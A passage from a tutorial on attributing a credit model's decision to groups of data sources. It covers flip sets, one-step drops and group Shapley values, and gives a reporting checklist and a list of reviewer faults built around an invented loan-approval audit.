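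Retraining without the tax record would not reduce accuracy, but retraining with both sources could produce a model that uses only the tax record. Removing that record alone would then reverse this approval, so the lender can't reuse the list of flip sets for a new model.

The audit supports the statements on the left but not those on the right:

| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| No single source failure reverses this approval when the pipeline inserts zeros. | This approval is robust to data failures. |
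| Losing both income sources reverses the approval, although each has a one-step drop of zero. | The income sources don't affect this decision. |
| The bureau record accounts for 2.2 of the 5.8 log-odds between this applicant and the all-zero baseline. | The bureau record is 38% of the reason for the approval. |
| A new model could do without the tax record if it kept the salary payments. | The deployed model doesn't need income data. |
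| Testing all 32 combinations found two minimal flip sets. | The approval depends on the bureau and repayment records. |

### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to repeat the analysis from the report. The last column fills in the checklist for the invented audit.

| Item | What to state | Invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | The inputs in each group, and when the analyst chose the grouping | Five groups by source, chosen before any results |
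| Output | The scale, the threshold and whether the analyst recorded decisions | Margin in log-odds, with the decision at 0 |
| Removal rule | The replacement values and the reason for them | Zeros, as the pipeline inserts in an outage |
| Reference data | The background records, their number and their date | None for the local measures, which use a fixed baseline |
| Loss | The formula and the outcome it uses | Squared error against the model's own output, and share of decisions changed |
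| Sample | The cases, how the analyst chose them and whether the model trained on them | One approved applicant; a hypothetical population for shuffling |
| Shuffles or sampled orders | The number and the random seed | None; all 32 combinations and exact averages |
| Uncertainty | Separate figures for sampling error, choice of cases and variation between models | No sampling error; one alternative model considered |
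| Retraining | Which numbers, if any, come from a new model | None in the results table; only the remarks on retraining |

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of cooperation, reports several of these details in a few sentences. It specifies the loss, the use of validation data for shuffling, the number of shuffles (30) and the version of the SHAP software. The version matters because defaults can change between releases.

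Mei and Lin also advise keeping the list of sampled orders so that others can audit the result. They add that every combination of inputs must make sense and be one the system can run. For instance, if a model version works only with a particular data format, the two belong in the same group.

### Faults a reviewer should look for

Simple arithmetic catches some errors. Group Shapley values should add up to the score minus the reference value, and the reviewer can check any one-step drop by running the model twice. Other faults require comparing the claims with the method:

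- The report calls a sum of absolute SHAP values a group Shapley value, which favors groups with many columns.
- The analyst changed the grouping after seeing the results, or tried several groupings and reported one.
- The local measures use different outputs or removal rules, but the report treats their disagreement as a finding about the model.
- A claim about an outage rests on retrained ablation, or on a baseline that the production system never inserts.
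- The report infers from zero one-step drops that several sources are irrelevant, without removing them together.
- A flip budget appears without the search method and its limit, or the report presents a failed search as proof that no flip set exists.
- The ranking separates groups whose values differ by less than the sampling error.
- The analysis explains a different model from the one in service, such as an average of several models or an earlier version.
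- The report treats importance as a cause of the outcome. Burk and colleagues warn that importance values don't establish causal effects.
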